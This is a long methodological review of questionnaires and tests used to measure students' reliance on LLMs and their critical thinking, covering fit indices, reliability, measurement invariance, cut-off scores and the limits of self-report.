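Factor analysis explains the correlations among many questionnaire items with a few underlying variables, called factors. If students who feel anxious without AI also tend to feel tense when they face a problem alone, a single factor, perhaps emotional dependence, might account for both answers. An item's loading is the strength of its link to a factor, usually between 0 and 1. Squaring the loading gives the share of the variation in answers to that item that the factor explains, which is 64% for a loading of 0.80.

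In exploratory factor analysis, the researcher infers the number of factors from the data. Wu and colleagues did this with their first 400 students and found four factors, which together explained 63% of the variation. Every item loaded between 0.74 and 0.81 on its intended factor. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher specifies in advance which items belong to which factor, then compares the correlations this model implies with the observed ones. Wu and colleagues tested their four factors this way on another 400 students, which is better than testing them on the same answers used to find them.

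The chi-square value is calculated from the gap between the correlations the model implies and the real ones. If the model is right, chi-square should be about equal to its degrees of freedom, roughly the number of ways the model could have failed to match the data. Hossain and Nawmi tested a five-factor model on 375 students and got a chi-square of 535 with 160 degrees of freedom, an excess of 375. Two common indices rescale this excess to make it easier to interpret.

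RMSEA, the root mean square error of approximation, spreads the excess over the degrees of freedom and the sample size:

RMSEA = √(375 / (160 × 374)) ≈ 0.079

Lower values are better, and researchers often accept 0.08 or less. CFI compares the model with a baseline in which no item correlates with any other. The published figures imply an excess of about 4,450 for the baseline, so CFI = 1 − 375/4,450 ≈ 0.92. The usual minimum is 0.90, so the five-factor model narrowly passes both tests.

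The main alternative, a model with one factor for each of the four types of reliance, fitted much worse, with a CFI of only 0.80. Splitting strategic reliance into two factors, Deliberate Use (planning when to use AI) and Critical Evaluation (checking what it produces), improved the fit. Students reported far more checking than planning, with averages of 5.1 and 3.5 out of 7. Hou and colleagues had found a similar division between reflective and cautious use with other students and another kind of task, which makes the split more credible. For anyone interested in over-reliance, this is probably the most useful finding from the scales so far, because a student who plans carefully but checks nothing can go unnoticed in a single score for "responsible use".

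Good fit is limited evidence of what a scale measures. Hossain and Nawmi also estimated their models with a method designed for ordered ratings, and even a single factor for all 20 items then had a CFI of 0.91, above the usual minimum, although its RMSEA was a poor 0.12. Wu and colleagues' CFI of 0.99 shows that their items fall into four groups. Items about football, cooking, sleep and money would also fall into four groups, so the CFI does not show whether "cognitive dependence" is the right name for any of Wu and colleagues' groups.

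### Reliability

Cronbach's alpha rises with the length of a scale as well as with its consistency. When the items are about equally variable, it depends on only two numbers, the number of items k and their average correlation r:

alpha = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With an average correlation of 0.40 between items, alpha is 1.6/2.2 ≈ 0.73 for four items and 4.8/5.4 ≈ 0.89 for twelve. The longer scale has a higher alpha even though its items are no more closely related. Deliberate Use in the GenAI-RTS has four items with an average correlation of 0.40, and its published alpha is 0.74, close to the predicted 0.73.

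A long scale can have a high alpha even when its parts are only weakly related. The AIDep-22 has a total alpha of 0.87, which Wu and colleagues call excellent, but its four dimensions correlate with one another at only 0.21 to 0.26, so a student's emotional dependence is a weak predictor of her loss of control. The total alpha would have been acceptable even if the dimensions had been completely unrelated. The alphas of the separate dimensions imply an average correlation of about 0.54 between items of the same dimension. Only 50 of the 231 possible pairs of items share a dimension, so if all other pairs had zero correlation, the average across all pairs would be 0.12. The formula for alpha then gives 22 × 0.12 / (1 + 21 × 0.12) ≈ 0.75, and researchers usually accept anything above 0.70.

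Careless respondents can also make answers look consistent, because people who repeat the same answer make the items correlate with one another. Of Hossain and Nawmi's 382 respondents, 28 gave more than 26 identical answers in a row, and four of them chose the same option throughout. Excluding these 28 barely changed the results. Hossain and Nawmi took this check from Hou and colleagues, and Jia and colleagues also removed people who gave the same answer to every item.

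Omega is a close relative of alpha that allows some items to be better than others. It is calculated from the loadings λ:

omega = (Σλ)² / ((Σλ)² + Σ(1 − λ²))

The loadings for Deliberate Use are 0.75, 0.82, 0.25 and 0.73, which gives a composite reliability of 6.50 / (6.50 + 2.17) ≈ 0.75. In the item that loads at 0.25, students say whether they avoid AI unless it suits objectives they have already set. It is the only one of the four about limiting AI use, and a student who avoids AI altogether can agree with it without planning anything.

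The average variance extracted (AVE) is the mean of the squared loadings and measures how much of the variation in the answers the factor explains. For Deliberate Use it is 0.46, below the usual minimum of 0.50. Without the weak item, AVE would be about 0.59 and omega about 0.81, making the scale more consistent. Hossain and Nawmi plan to reword or replace the item.

Very high consistency also has a drawback, because four items that ask nearly the same question give a precise measure of something narrow. In the other four parts of the GenAI-RTS, the items correlate at about 0.6 on average, above the 0.20 to 0.40 that some specialists recommend, and Hossain and Nawmi acknowledge that the items are partly redundant.

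Alpha and omega are calculated from answers given in a single sitting, so they cannot show whether a person's score lasts. This matters most for dependence, which is by definition a lasting state. To find out, researchers would have to give the same people the questionnaire again a few weeks later, which Hossain and Nawmi say they have not yet done.

### Telling neighbouring constructs apart

Discriminant validity is evidence that two scores measure different things. The heterotrait-monotrait ratio, or HTMT, divides the average correlation between items from two different scales by the typical correlation between items within each scale. A ratio near 1 means that items correlate about as strongly across the two scales as within them, so the scales probably measure the same thing. The strict cutoff is 0.85, and a more lenient one is 0.90.

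The ratio for instrumental and dialogic reliance is 0.89. Items from the same type correlate at about 0.62 and items from different types at about 0.56, so the distinction is slight. Hossain and Nawmi anticipated this and decided beforehand to test whether the types are distinct by comparing models. Combining the two types lowered the CFI by 0.135, so they conclude that the types are distinct.

That comparison is unfair, however. Combining instrumental and dialogic reliance would only reduce the five factors to four, so the three-factor model must also combine planning with checking, which by itself accounts for most of the loss of fit. The right comparison is with the four-factor model, which already combines planning and checking. From there, the CFI falls only from 0.795 to 0.781, or from 0.938 to 0.937 with the method for ordered ratings. Asking an AI to rephrase a sentence and brainstorming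 with it may well be different habits, but the questionnaire hardly separates them.

The scale does distinguish checking from dependent reliance. Critical Evaluation and dependent reliance correlate at only −0.09, and their HTMT is 0.17. The negative correlation is surprisingly weak, since a student who accepts output by default should seldom verify it. This suggests that many students do both at different times, or that nearly everyone likes to report checking.

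### Two scales called "dependence"

Suppose a student hands all her statistics exercises to an LLM, never checks the answers and feels calm about it, even when the LLM is down. She would agree with most of the dependent items in the GenAI-RTS, only one of which mentions feeling uneasy, but she would have low withdrawal scores on the Generative AI Dependency Scale. A classmate who does every exercise herself but becomes anxious when she can't confirm her answers with an LLM would show the opposite pattern. Either student might count as dependent in a published study, depending on the questionnaire it used.

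The same problem can arise within one scale. On the AIDep-22, a student who gives every functional and cognitive item 5 out of 5 and every other item 2 averages 3.5, the same as a student who gives the emotional and loss-of-control items 5 and the others 2. The first student needs practice in working alone, while the second may need help with anxiety. Researchers should therefore report the four dimensions separately, particularly because they correlate so weakly.

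The scales also give conflicting evidence on whether dependence is a single thing. The affective, behavioural and cognitive parts of Jia and colleagues' scale correlate with one another at 0.52 to 0.61, more than twice as strongly as the comparable parts of the AIDep-22. Academic self-efficacy, a student's confidence in her ability to study, correlates at −0.46 with the AIDep-22 and at +0.22 with Jia and colleagues' scale. Both teams studied Chinese undergraduates, but at different universities and with different self-efficacy questionnaires, so the content of the dependence scales is only one possible explanation.

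Some scales also include the harm they are supposed to predict. One item in the AIDep-22 reads "After using AI, my ability to independently analyze and solve problems has declined." Another is about becoming less inclined to think for oneself after long use. If a researcher finds that people with high AIDep-22 scores report weaker critical thinking, part of the correlation comes from the overlap between the two questionnaires. The Generative AI Dependency Scale creates the same problem for any study of the consequences of dependency, because "negative consequences" is one of its three parts.

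Such items also rely on students to judge their own ability, which they did poorly in the Virginia Tech physics class. A student who relies on an LLM for everything and wrongly believes that she is learning will disagree with these items, and so will score lower on the scale than a more perceptive classmate. Researchers who want to study harm should leave these items out and measure the harm separately, preferably with a test.

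Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiation under pressure*, take a more neutral approach. They surveyed 1,157 Chinese graduate students with an 18-item scale that has two parts, functional and existential dependence. They treat dependence as a continuum from using AI for efficiency to using it in place of one's own judgement, and state that a high score is not always a bad sign. This definition doesn't assume harm, but as a result the score can't identify over-reliance.

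### Checking the scores against something else

Interviews can show whether people mean what their ratings suggest. Hossain and Nawmi interviewed 14 students with high, medium and low scores, for about 46 minutes on average. All 14 described several types of reliance, depending on the assignment, so the four types describe habits better than people. Seven had at some time had AI do all of their writing, but all seven said this was in the past. They may have changed, or they may not have wanted to admit to a current habit, in which case the questionnaire underestimates dependent reliance. Another student had cut back on AI after a disputed accusation of cheating, but her questionnaire answers would look like those of someone who limits her use in order to learn.

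Researchers also check whether scores relate to other measures as expected, but this is weak evidence if the other measure has the same flaw. Hossain (2026), in *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, found that strategic users, the most careful group, had the lowest scores on every writing outcome. This happened because the outcome items began "I use generative AI tools to" and then named a benefit, such as originality, so a student who writes an original essay without AI has to disagree. Hossain argues that such items measure how much AI contributes to the work, and so give higher scores to students who depend on it more.

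The AIDep-22 has a milder version of this problem. Wu and colleagues present its negative correlation with academic self-efficacy as evidence of validity, but one of its 22 items is about feeling inadequate in one's studies without AI, which is close to a self-efficacy question.

Records of what students typed would be much better evidence. Of these five scales, only Hou and colleagues' has been checked against such records, and according to Hossain and Nawmi the check covered only the chat histories of high scorers. It therefore can't rule out that low scorers' histories look the same, in which case the scale would not be measuring behaviour at all.

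### Comparing groups

Comparing average reliance scores between groups, such as men and women or first-generation students and others, is fair only if people with the same level of reliance give the same answers whichever group they belong to. If men were less willing than women to admit unease, for example, an item about feeling uneasy without AI would make women appear more dependent than men who rely on it equally.

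Researchers test for this, which they call measurement invariance, by fitting the model to both groups and adding restrictions in steps. Configural invariance means that the same items belong to the same factors in both groups. Metric invariance means that the loadings are also equal. Scalar invariance adds that the intercepts are equal, so people with the same level of the factor give each item the same average rating. Researchers can compare group averages only if scalar invariance holds. The fit should hardly worsen at each step, and a common limit is a fall in CFI of 0.01.

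The GenAI-RTS easily passed tests of invariance between men and women, first-generation and other students, and students of science and technology and those in other fields. The CFI never fell by more than 0.002. Hossain and Nawmi believe theirs is the first reliance scale with evidence of scalar invariance across such groups. They had too few students to test it across racial groups or for the 25 non-binary and transgender students.

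A scale can pass a measurement invariance test and still give biased comparisons between groups. If first-generation students understated their reliance to a similar degree on every item, the loadings and intercepts could still match, and the understatement would look like a real difference in reliance.

Wu and colleagues report that men score slightly higher than women on the AIDep-22, 4.01 against 3.91, and that education students score higher than those in the natural sciences. They tested invariance only between their two samples, and only up to the metric level, so these differences may partly reflect how the groups use the rating scale. Nobody has tested whether any of these scales works the same way in English and Chinese, which makes comparisons between countries unsafe.

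### The dispute over "AI addiction"

Many psychologists object to scales that borrow their items from addiction research. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, question the idea of ChatGPT addiction. They find no solid evidence that people become clinically addicted to such tools, according to an account of their paper in the Romanian newspaper Bursa (*Study*, 2025). Loscalzo, writing in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, places AI chatbot dependence in a trend towards treating common behaviour as a disorder, alongside "milk tea addiction" and problematic watching of videos of people eating. Loscalzo fears that this trend will discredit research on behavioural addiction.

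If "I get frustrated or irritable when I am unable to use generative AI" counts as a withdrawal symptom, then so should irritation at a closed library or a broken laptop. Some people will agree with such statements about any useful tool. Clinical addiction requires more, above all serious harm that continues because the person can't stop, and a student who finishes her degree with the help of an LLM may show no such harm.

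Calling a behaviour an addiction can also change what people report. *Could it be that we aren't as addicted to social media*, an article in the Greek newspaper To Vima, describes an experiment in which researchers asked 824 adults about their Instagram use. When the researchers suggested that frequent use might be an addiction, many participants were willing to call themselves addicted even without real symptoms. A questionnaire full of phrases such as "I can't control myself" could plausibly have a similar effect on students who use AI.

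Shen (2026), who studied why people become addicted to chatbots, accepts that researchers should avoid treating everyday behaviour as an illness, but argues that this caution may leave real problems undiagnosed. *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), the University of British Columbia's account of that research, attributes part of the problem to design, since chatbots grant almost any request instantly and with little effort. Its examples include chatbots that play a celebrity in love with the user or a character from a book. People who can't leave such a companion may well need help, but a questionnaire that asked only about homework would miss them.

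Wu and colleagues use another safeguard, measuring loss of control separately so that a student who uses AI intensively for one project need not count as addicted. The principle is sound, but their results give some reason to doubt that the items measure loss of control. The average score was 3.87 out of 5, so the typical student agreed with statements such as having almost no control over how often and how long she uses AI. Yet about three-quarters of the students used AI between one and four times a week, and another 11% used it rarely or never, which seems too little for so many of them to have lost control.

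For everyday learning, the critics have the stronger case. The skipped-practice standard doesn't require distress or compulsion, and a calm student who hands over all her exercises may lose more than an anxious one who checks everything. Addiction-style scales may still be useful for finding the few learners who want to stop and can't, if researchers confirm the result with interviews.

### Why there is no cut-off score

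A cut-off is a score above which a person counts as over-reliant. Of these teams, only Wu and colleagues propose score bands. An average below 2.50 on the AIDep-22 means low dependence, 2.50 to 3.49 moderate and 3.50 or more high. They chose these ranges for ease of interpretation and offer no evidence that students above 3.50 are worse off than those below. Their 800 students averaged 3.94 (standard deviation 0.39). If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, about 87% of the students would count as highly dependent, in a group where most people use AI a few times a week.

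Other researchers have been more cautious. Liu and Liu use the Generative AI Dependency Scale only as a continuous score and reject any diagnostic reading. Hossain and Nawmi propose no cut-off either, and warn universities not to use the GenAI-RTS to look for misconduct. For research purposes, they did classify each student by the type of reliance on which the student scored highest, and only 17 of the 382 were classified as dependent. This is not an estimate of how many students rely on AI too much, because a student who scores 5.0 for dependent reliance and 5.1 for dialogic reliance counts as dialogic, while one who scores 3.0 for dependent reliance and lower for everything else counts as dependent.

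To set a cut-off properly, researchers would need an independent way of identifying people who rely on AI too much, such as testing them without AI on work they have supposedly learned. They could then count how many of these people each cut-off identifies and how many others it flags by mistake. Suppose 50 of 1,000 students can't do their coursework without AI. A cut-off that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would pick out 40 students who need help and 95 who don't. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to the students who are flagged. Offering the 95 a study-skills class would do them little harm, but wrongly accusing them would harm them.

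Nobody has published such a comparison for any of these scales. Flagging the top tenth of scorers would avoid the need for one, but the share flagged would be the same whether over-reliance was rare or universal.

Even a well-tested cut-off would apply only to certain people and for a limited time. A hospital analyst and a statistics student could give identical answers about leaving calculations to an LLM, but only the student would be skipping practice she needs. The cut-off could also become outdated as LLMs make fewer errors, because rarely questioning their accuracy, which counts towards dependent reliance on the GenAI-RTS, would matter less.

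## Measuring critical thinking by questionnaire and by test

Researchers testing the claim that LLMs weaken critical thinking have to measure critical thinking as well as reliance, using a questionnaire or a test. Questionnaires are much quicker. Choudhuri and colleagues measured trust, AI use and three habits of thought in a survey that took students seven to ten minutes, while the California Critical Thinking Skills Test alone takes about 45 minutes. The choice matters because the two methods often give different results for the same person.

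### What people say about their thinking

The Critical Thinking Disposition Scale (CTDS) has 11 statements, which people rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". *The development and psychometric validation of a critical thinking disposition scale* (Sosu, 2013) found two factors in the answers of 467 education students and then tested them on another 371. The first, critical openness, is the willingness to consider new ideas and other people's views. The second, reflective scepticism, is the habit of questioning evidence and looking back on one's own decisions. One of the statements measuring reflective scepticism is "I usually check the credibility of the source of information before making judgements."

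The scale is fairly internally consistent. Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 299 students and found an alpha of 0.75 for openness, after dropping a weak item, and 0.83 for scepticism. Later validation studies disagree about whether the scale has one factor or two.

As with reliance scales, the names can be misleading. The CTDS has a statement about re-evaluating one's experiences to learn from them, and the Reflective Thinking Scale, which is supposed to measure something else, has one about re-appraising one's experience to learn from it. A correlation between the two scales would therefore partly reflect this shared question. Conversely, habits that sound closely related may hardly overlap. Choudhuri and colleagues found a heterotrait-monotrait ratio of only 0.07 between critical thinking and the need for understanding, so students who wanted to know why a method works were about as likely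 as others to say that they question claims.

Yan, Fang and Zou (2026), in *The association between generative AI use and university students' critical thinking*, gave 421 Chinese undergraduates eight items from the Chinese Critical Thinking Scale. The items form a part called Critical Analytical Skills, but students rate themselves on them rather than solving problems. One sample item is about following structured steps when solving problems. Another is about making different decisions in different situations, which nearly everyone does. A third reads "I often consider the views of my parents and elders when making decisions."

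A student could agree with that last item whether or not she thinks critically. One student might ask her father whether to take a job, compare his reasons with her own and decide against his advice, while another might take the job because her father told her to. Both consider their elders' views, but only the first evaluates them. If "an LLM" replaced "my parents and elders", the item would fit easily into a reliance scale. An item closer to critical thinking would be "When my parents give me advice, I ask myself what it is based on."

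The item has some merit. The meta-analysis *Critical thinking disposition in Chinese students* notes that Chinese educators emphasise an ethical side of critical thinking, which includes awareness of social hierarchy and which existing instruments leave out. On that view, weighing what elders think is part of judging well. But *Exploring the association between parental rearing styles and medical students' critical thinking* points out that Chinese adults often consider children impolite if they question authority, so some students probably agree with the item out of deference. In the Chinese version of the California Critical Thinking Disposition Inventory, by contrast, agreeing that one should turn to others presumably counts against the student. *The relationship between academic passions and critical thinking* gives a sample item from its part on maturity of judgement, which describes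 asking other people for the answer as the best way to solve a problem.

Yan and colleagues also report a puzzling average total of 37.6 out of 40 for eight items rated from 1 to 5, or 4.7 per item. Their other three scales average between 3.3 and 3.5 per item. Either almost all the students in their survey strongly agreed that they think well, or the total includes more than eight items.

Social desirability is a problem here too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Critical Thinking*, dispositions are difficult to assess in a multiple-choice format when people know that a low score will have bad consequences. Facione, who co-developed the California inventory, replies that North American students admit to unflattering habits. Many agree that they would give any reason that worked to win someone over, and their national average on truth-seeking is only middling.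 But he accepts that a Japanese translation seems to elicit the answers people think they should give.

### What a test taker does

The Watson–Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal, which employers also use, consists of short passages followed by statements to judge. The test taker decides how likely an inference is to be true, whether a speaker has assumed something, whether a conclusion follows logically, whether the facts support an interpretation, and whether an argument is strong or weak. The usual short version has 40 questions and takes about half an hour. The score is the number of correct answers, and its Cronbach's alpha is usually about 0.8.

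The California Critical Thinking Skills Test has 34 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. Facione writes that they require no specialised knowledge beyond a modest high-school education. With four options per question, someone who guesses every answer will get eight or nine right on average. The original version has an internal consistency (alpha) of about 0.7. A Chinese test modelled on it had an internal consistency of 0.64 in *Impacts of university lockdown during the coronavirus pandemic*, which also cites a correlation of 0.63 between scores one month apart. If scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, a retest correlation of 0.63 means that a student's two scores will typically differ by about 4 points (5 × √(2 × 0.37) ≈ 4.3) even if her skill has not changed. For the average of 200 students, this error is only 0.3 points. The test can therefore show a decline in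 a group but not in a particular student.

The Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment presents each of its everyday scenarios twice. The test taker first writes a short answer, which a marker scores with a guide, and then chooses or rates options. The test can take more than an hour, or about 20 minutes without the written part. Its overall reliability was not high among Dutch-speaking first-year education students. People who score higher report fewer bad outcomes in their own lives, but this evidence also relies on self-report.

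An invented item shows what the written part adds:

A gym manager finds that members who chose to join a six-week programme have a resting pulse 6 beats a minute lower than those who did not, and concludes that the programme lowers the pulse.

The test taker names two things she would want to know before accepting the conclusion. She gets one point for asking about the members' pulses before the programme, and one for asking how those who joined differ from the rest, for instance in age. She gets no point for asking about the programme's price. She then chooses the most serious problem from four options, and gets a third point for "Fitter members may have been more likely to join". The wrong options might be that a difference of six beats is hard to measure, that most members did not join, and that six weeks is short.

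A student who writes nothing useful but recognises the right option scores 1 out of 3, and she had a one-in-four chance of guessing it. A classmate who thinks of both objections herself scores 3. The written points are more relevant for someone who learns with an LLM, because the LLM's answers do not come with a list of possible objections. A Watson–Glaser question about the same passage might offer the statement "The members who joined did not already have a lower pulse", which the test taker should mark as an assumption the manager made. With only two options, she would be right half the time by guessing.

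### Shortened and home-made tests

Studies of AI use often replace these tests with something shorter. Bari, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 22 people, mostly students, and gave them seven reasoning questions. One was the well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, though the answer that first comes to mind is 10. Another question asked how long five workers would take to do a job that takes ten workers ten days. The Critical Thinking Score is the percentage of correct answers, and the average was 68%.

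Each question is worth 14 points on that scale, so one arithmetic slip lowers a person's score considerably. The questions also cover very little of critical thinking. None of those Bari and colleagues describe requires judging a source or weighing an argument, and the workers question tests proportional reasoning. They acknowledge that such puzzles give only a partial view. They did sit with each respondent, which is an advantage in 2026, when anyone taking an unsupervised online test can paste the questions into an LLM.

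Shortening an established test can also make it a worse measure. Dziubanovska and Maslii, in *Machine Learning for Predictive Evaluation of Students’ Interactions with AI-Generated Content* (2025), gave an adapted Watson–Glaser test to 210 Ukrainian economics students, who averaged 15.9 out of 26 points. As evidence of the test's internal consistency, they report that each of its five parts has a correlation of between 0.36 and 0.56 with the total.

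These correlations are much weaker evidence than they look, because the total includes each part. Five unrelated parts, if equally variable, would each correlate with their total at 1/√5 ≈ 0.45, and the average here is 0.48. That implies an average correlation between the parts of only about 0.04, and an alpha across the five of 5 × 0.035 / (1 + 4 × 0.035) ≈ 0.15. A low alpha could be defended on the grounds, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a test of several distinct abilities should not be expected to have high internal consistency, but then the single total on which Dziubanovska and Maslii base their analysis has no clear meaning.

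### Giving the same people both kinds of measure

In most studies that measured critical thinking with both a questionnaire and a test, the two scores were only loosely related, which suggests that people don't judge their own thinking accurately.

| Who | Self-report | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 193 tenth-grade pupils (Facione) | California disposition inventory | California skills test | 0.41 |
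| 1,557 nursing students (Facione) | California disposition inventory | California skills test | 0.20 |
| 376 American adults (Lau and colleagues) | Critical thinking in AI use | CTDS, another questionnaire | 0.70 |
| The same 376 adults | Critical thinking in AI use | Cognitive Reflection Test | −0.09 |
| 191 adults (Lau and colleagues) | Critical thinking in AI use | Accuracy in a fact-checking task | 0.25 |
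| 210 students (Dziubanovska and Maslii) | Checking what AI says | Adapted Watson–Glaser | 0.59 |

A correlation of 0.20 means that one measure accounts for 4% of the variation in the other, and 0.41 means 17%. Low reliability only partly explains why these correlations are not higher. If the skills test has a reliability of 0.7 and the questionnaire 0.9, perfectly reliable instruments would raise the 0.20 to about 0.25 and the 0.41 to about 0.52. *Enhancing academic success in higher education* summarises more recent research that also finds low to moderate correlations between skills and dispositions. An imperfect correlation is to be expected because skill and disposition are different things, but it means that a questionnaire cannot replace a test.

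Lau, Low and colleagues (2025) make the clearest comparison in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*. They wrote a 13-item questionnaire on how people verify AI output, try to understand how AI works and reflect on its effects. It correlated at 0.70 with the CTDS, which is unsurprising because they adapted some of the items from that scale. They expected high scorers also to do better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick questions such as the bat-and-ball problem. In one question, people have to say how much dirt is in a hole of a given size, and only 35% correctly said none. High scorers on the questionnaire did no better on the test, and if anything slightly worse.

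Lau and colleagues blame the test for this result, arguing that it mostly reflects intelligence and numeracy and that many people online have seen such questions before. Both objections are reasonable, but they considered the test suitable until they saw the result. They then designed a task that matched the questionnaire more closely, in which people judged twelve statements from a chatbot as correct or incorrect and could look things up. People who scored one point higher on the five-point questionnaire were, on average, 7 percentage points more accurate, a difference of less than one statement in twelve. In a writing task, the questionnaire explained 9% of the variation in people's ratings of their own depth of reflection, but only 3% of the variation in the grades an LLM gave their texts.

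The correlation of 0.59 in the Ukrainian study looks like an exception, and it is hard to believe. Dziubanovska and Maslii used students' answers about checking, doubting and consulting others to predict who would score in the top quarter on the test. Their model reached an AUC of 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If answers to the checking question and test scores both roughly followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.59 would give an AUC of about 0.78 from that question alone.

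### Why people misjudge their own thinking

To rate her own critical thinking accurately, a student has to know what good critical thinking looks like. A student who believes that checking sources means asking the LLM "Are you sure?" will strongly agree with the CTDS statement about checking sources. A classmate who knows that a genuine source can still fail to support a claim will remember several times she didn't check for this, and may only "somewhat agree". Justin Kruger and David Dunning made this argument in 1999 about people who do badly at logic and grammar, saying that they lack the skill they would need to notice their mistakes.

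Part of the pattern is arithmetic, though. If everyone rated themselves slightly above average regardless of ability, the weakest would overrate themselves most, even if they were no worse than others at judging their own ability. Evidence that poor students really are worse judges is mixed. *Flexibility to Change the Solution* describes inconsistent findings on how accurately students assess themselves, although some studies find that those with higher marks do it more precisely. Under either explanation, self-ratings are a poor guide to individual skill. 张 describes a study of young people in the Philippines in which 63% were confident they could recognise fake news, but only 26% could do so accurately.

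AI help can widen the gap between students' confidence and their ability. When an LLM gives a statistics student the correct test and a clear interpretation, she may mistake the ease of following the answer for the ability to produce it. She also gets a good mark, which she reasonably treats as evidence of her own ability. According to 张, a 2023 study found that people who had searched the web for explanations became more confident in their own ability to explain. Choudhuri and colleagues cite research on programming students who felt more confident and finished faster with AI but had trouble explaining their own solutions. Most of Bari and colleagues' respondents also reported more confidence after they began using AI regularly, but this finding relies on 22 people's memories of how confident they used to be.

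A self-rating questionnaire could show improvement in a student who has learned nothing, or a decline that has not happened. A student who compares her rough first attempts with an LLM's polished reasoning every day may start to rate herself lower while her skill stays the same. Teaching can also lower self-ratings, because a student who learns what careful checking involves may realise how rarely she does it.

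### Is critical thinking one ability?

The tests above rely on the assumption that critical thinking is general enough to measure with everyday problems. The philosopher Robert Ennis defended this view, arguing that some principles apply in every field, for example that a correlation does not establish a cause. The philosopher John McPeck objected that thinking is always about something, so no one can be good at it in general. Kirschner similarly holds that critical thinking makes sense only within a discipline.

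The gym item shows why the dispute is hard to settle. It supposedly needs no special knowledge, but a test taker who knows that fit people have a lower resting pulse will spot the problem at once. Someone who doesn't has to rely on the general rule that people who choose to join may differ from those who don't. 张 makes the related point that students who can distinguish correlation from causation in class may still not notice when the two are confused in real life.

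Facione's figures give some support to each side. Among 143 nursing students, scores on the California test correlated at 0.72 with scores on the verbal part of the Graduate Record Examination, an American entrance test for postgraduate study. So the test does measure something general, but that may largely be verbal reasoning. In two other groups, its correlations with the Watson–Glaser, which should measure the same thing, were only 0.41 and 0.54. Different definitions of critical thinking probably explain some of this mismatch. Liu (2014), in *Assessing Critical Thinking in Higher Education*, found that the frameworks behind such tests overlap but differ widely in their central elements.

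Facione also reports that California scores were almost unrelated to how many college credits students had earned (a correlation of 0.03 among 473 students). The study did not follow students over time, so this doesn't prove that college fails to teach critical thinking. But if years of coursework make little difference to scores, a few months of leaving homework to an LLM probably won't either.

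A general decline in critical thinking is therefore the least likely effect for a study to detect, at least in the short run. If the subject-bound view is mostly right, a statistics student who skips her exercises will become worse at judging statistical claims, but her answers about pulses, shopping or politics may not change. A study that gave her only the California test would find no harm but could not rule it out. A critical-thinking test in the subject where students used the LLM would be more sensitive, and physics educators have written one of this kind on electricity and magnetism. A low score on such a test could mean either poor reasoning or missing knowledge, though either is a loss for a student who was supposed to learn both.

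### Choosing a measure for research on LLMs

A questionnaire can show whether people who use LLMs heavily see themselves as less inclined to question things. Researchers can give it to thousands of people and repeat it cheaply to see whether they describe themselves differently over time. Such data do not support headlines that turn "students report questioning less" into "AI makes students worse at thinking".

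A standard test is the right choice for claims about general ability, provided students take it without AI and the researcher compares groups rather than individuals. Short puzzle sets are a defensible measure of whether people resist a tempting first answer, which matters when an LLM's reply sounds plausible, but they are too narrow to support claims about critical thinking as a whole. To find out whether skipping practice has weakened a learner's skills, the researcher needs to test her on new problems from the subject she was studying.

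Test scores also depend on effort. Facione warns that students may not do their best when nothing depends on the result, and some will guess. This is a particular problem in research on LLMs, because people who dislike effort may both use the tools more and give up sooner on a dull 45-minute test. Researchers would then mistake their lack of effort for a lack of skill. Paying for correct answers, or recording how long people spend on each question, would help to tell the two apart.

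## Reading the correlations between AI reliance and critical thinking

Researchers can quickly and cheaply correlate AI reliance with critical thinking by using a cross-sectional survey, which measures both in the same people at one time. Much of the evidence people quote for the claim that AI weakens thinking comes from such surveys. Most of them find that people who use or depend on AI more have lower critical-thinking scores. But the published correlations range from about −0.5 to +0.24, and in most of the studies the critical-thinking score is people's own rating of their thinking.

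### Students who rated their own thinking

Between April and June 2025, Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed students in science, technology, engineering and maths classes at five North American universities, reaching them through their instructors. The team dropped 93 of the 392 responses because they were incomplete, followed a pattern or failed an attention check. The remaining 299 students rated their trust in generative AI, their routine use of it in coursework, and three habits of thought: reflection (noticing gaps in one's own understanding), need for understanding (wanting to know why a method works), and critical thinking (the openness and scepticism that the Critical Thinking Disposition Scale measures).

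The team used structural equation modelling, in which the researcher draws arrows between constructs and software estimates a path coefficient for each arrow. A standardised path coefficient is the average difference in the outcome, in standard deviations, between people who are one standard deviation apart on the predictor and equal on the outcome's other predictors. If an outcome has only one predictor, the coefficient equals the correlation. The path from AI use to critical thinking is −0.41, so a student whose use is one standard deviation above average would typically rate her critical thinking 0.41 standard deviations below average, at about the 34th percentile. The paths from AI use to reflection and to need for understanding are −0.66 and −0.21, and the path from trust in AI to AI use is +0.64.

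Choudhuri and colleagues also report f², which measures how much a predictor adds to the explanation of an outcome:

f² = (R² with the predictor − R² without it) / (1 − R² with the predictor)

R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictors explain. For critical thinking, AI use explains 0.41² ≈ 0.17, so the effect size f² = R²/(1 − R²) is 0.17/0.83 ≈ 0.20. By convention, an f² of 0.02 is small, 0.15 medium and 0.35 large, so the link with AI use is medium for critical thinking, large for reflection (f² = 0.51) and small for need for understanding (f² = 0.12). The other 83% of the variation in self-rated critical thinking comes from other factors and measurement error.

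The team drew the arrows in its model based on its theory. The students answered all the questions in one sitting, so the model can't show whether the AI use or the habits of thought came first.

Yuan, Liu and Yang (2026), in *The Impact of Generative AI Dependence on University Students’ Creativity*, found a link of similar size in a survey of 142 students at a Chinese university. Dependence on AI, measured with three items, correlated at −0.44 with a 17-item self-rating of critical thinking. Because the sample is small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.56 to −0.30.

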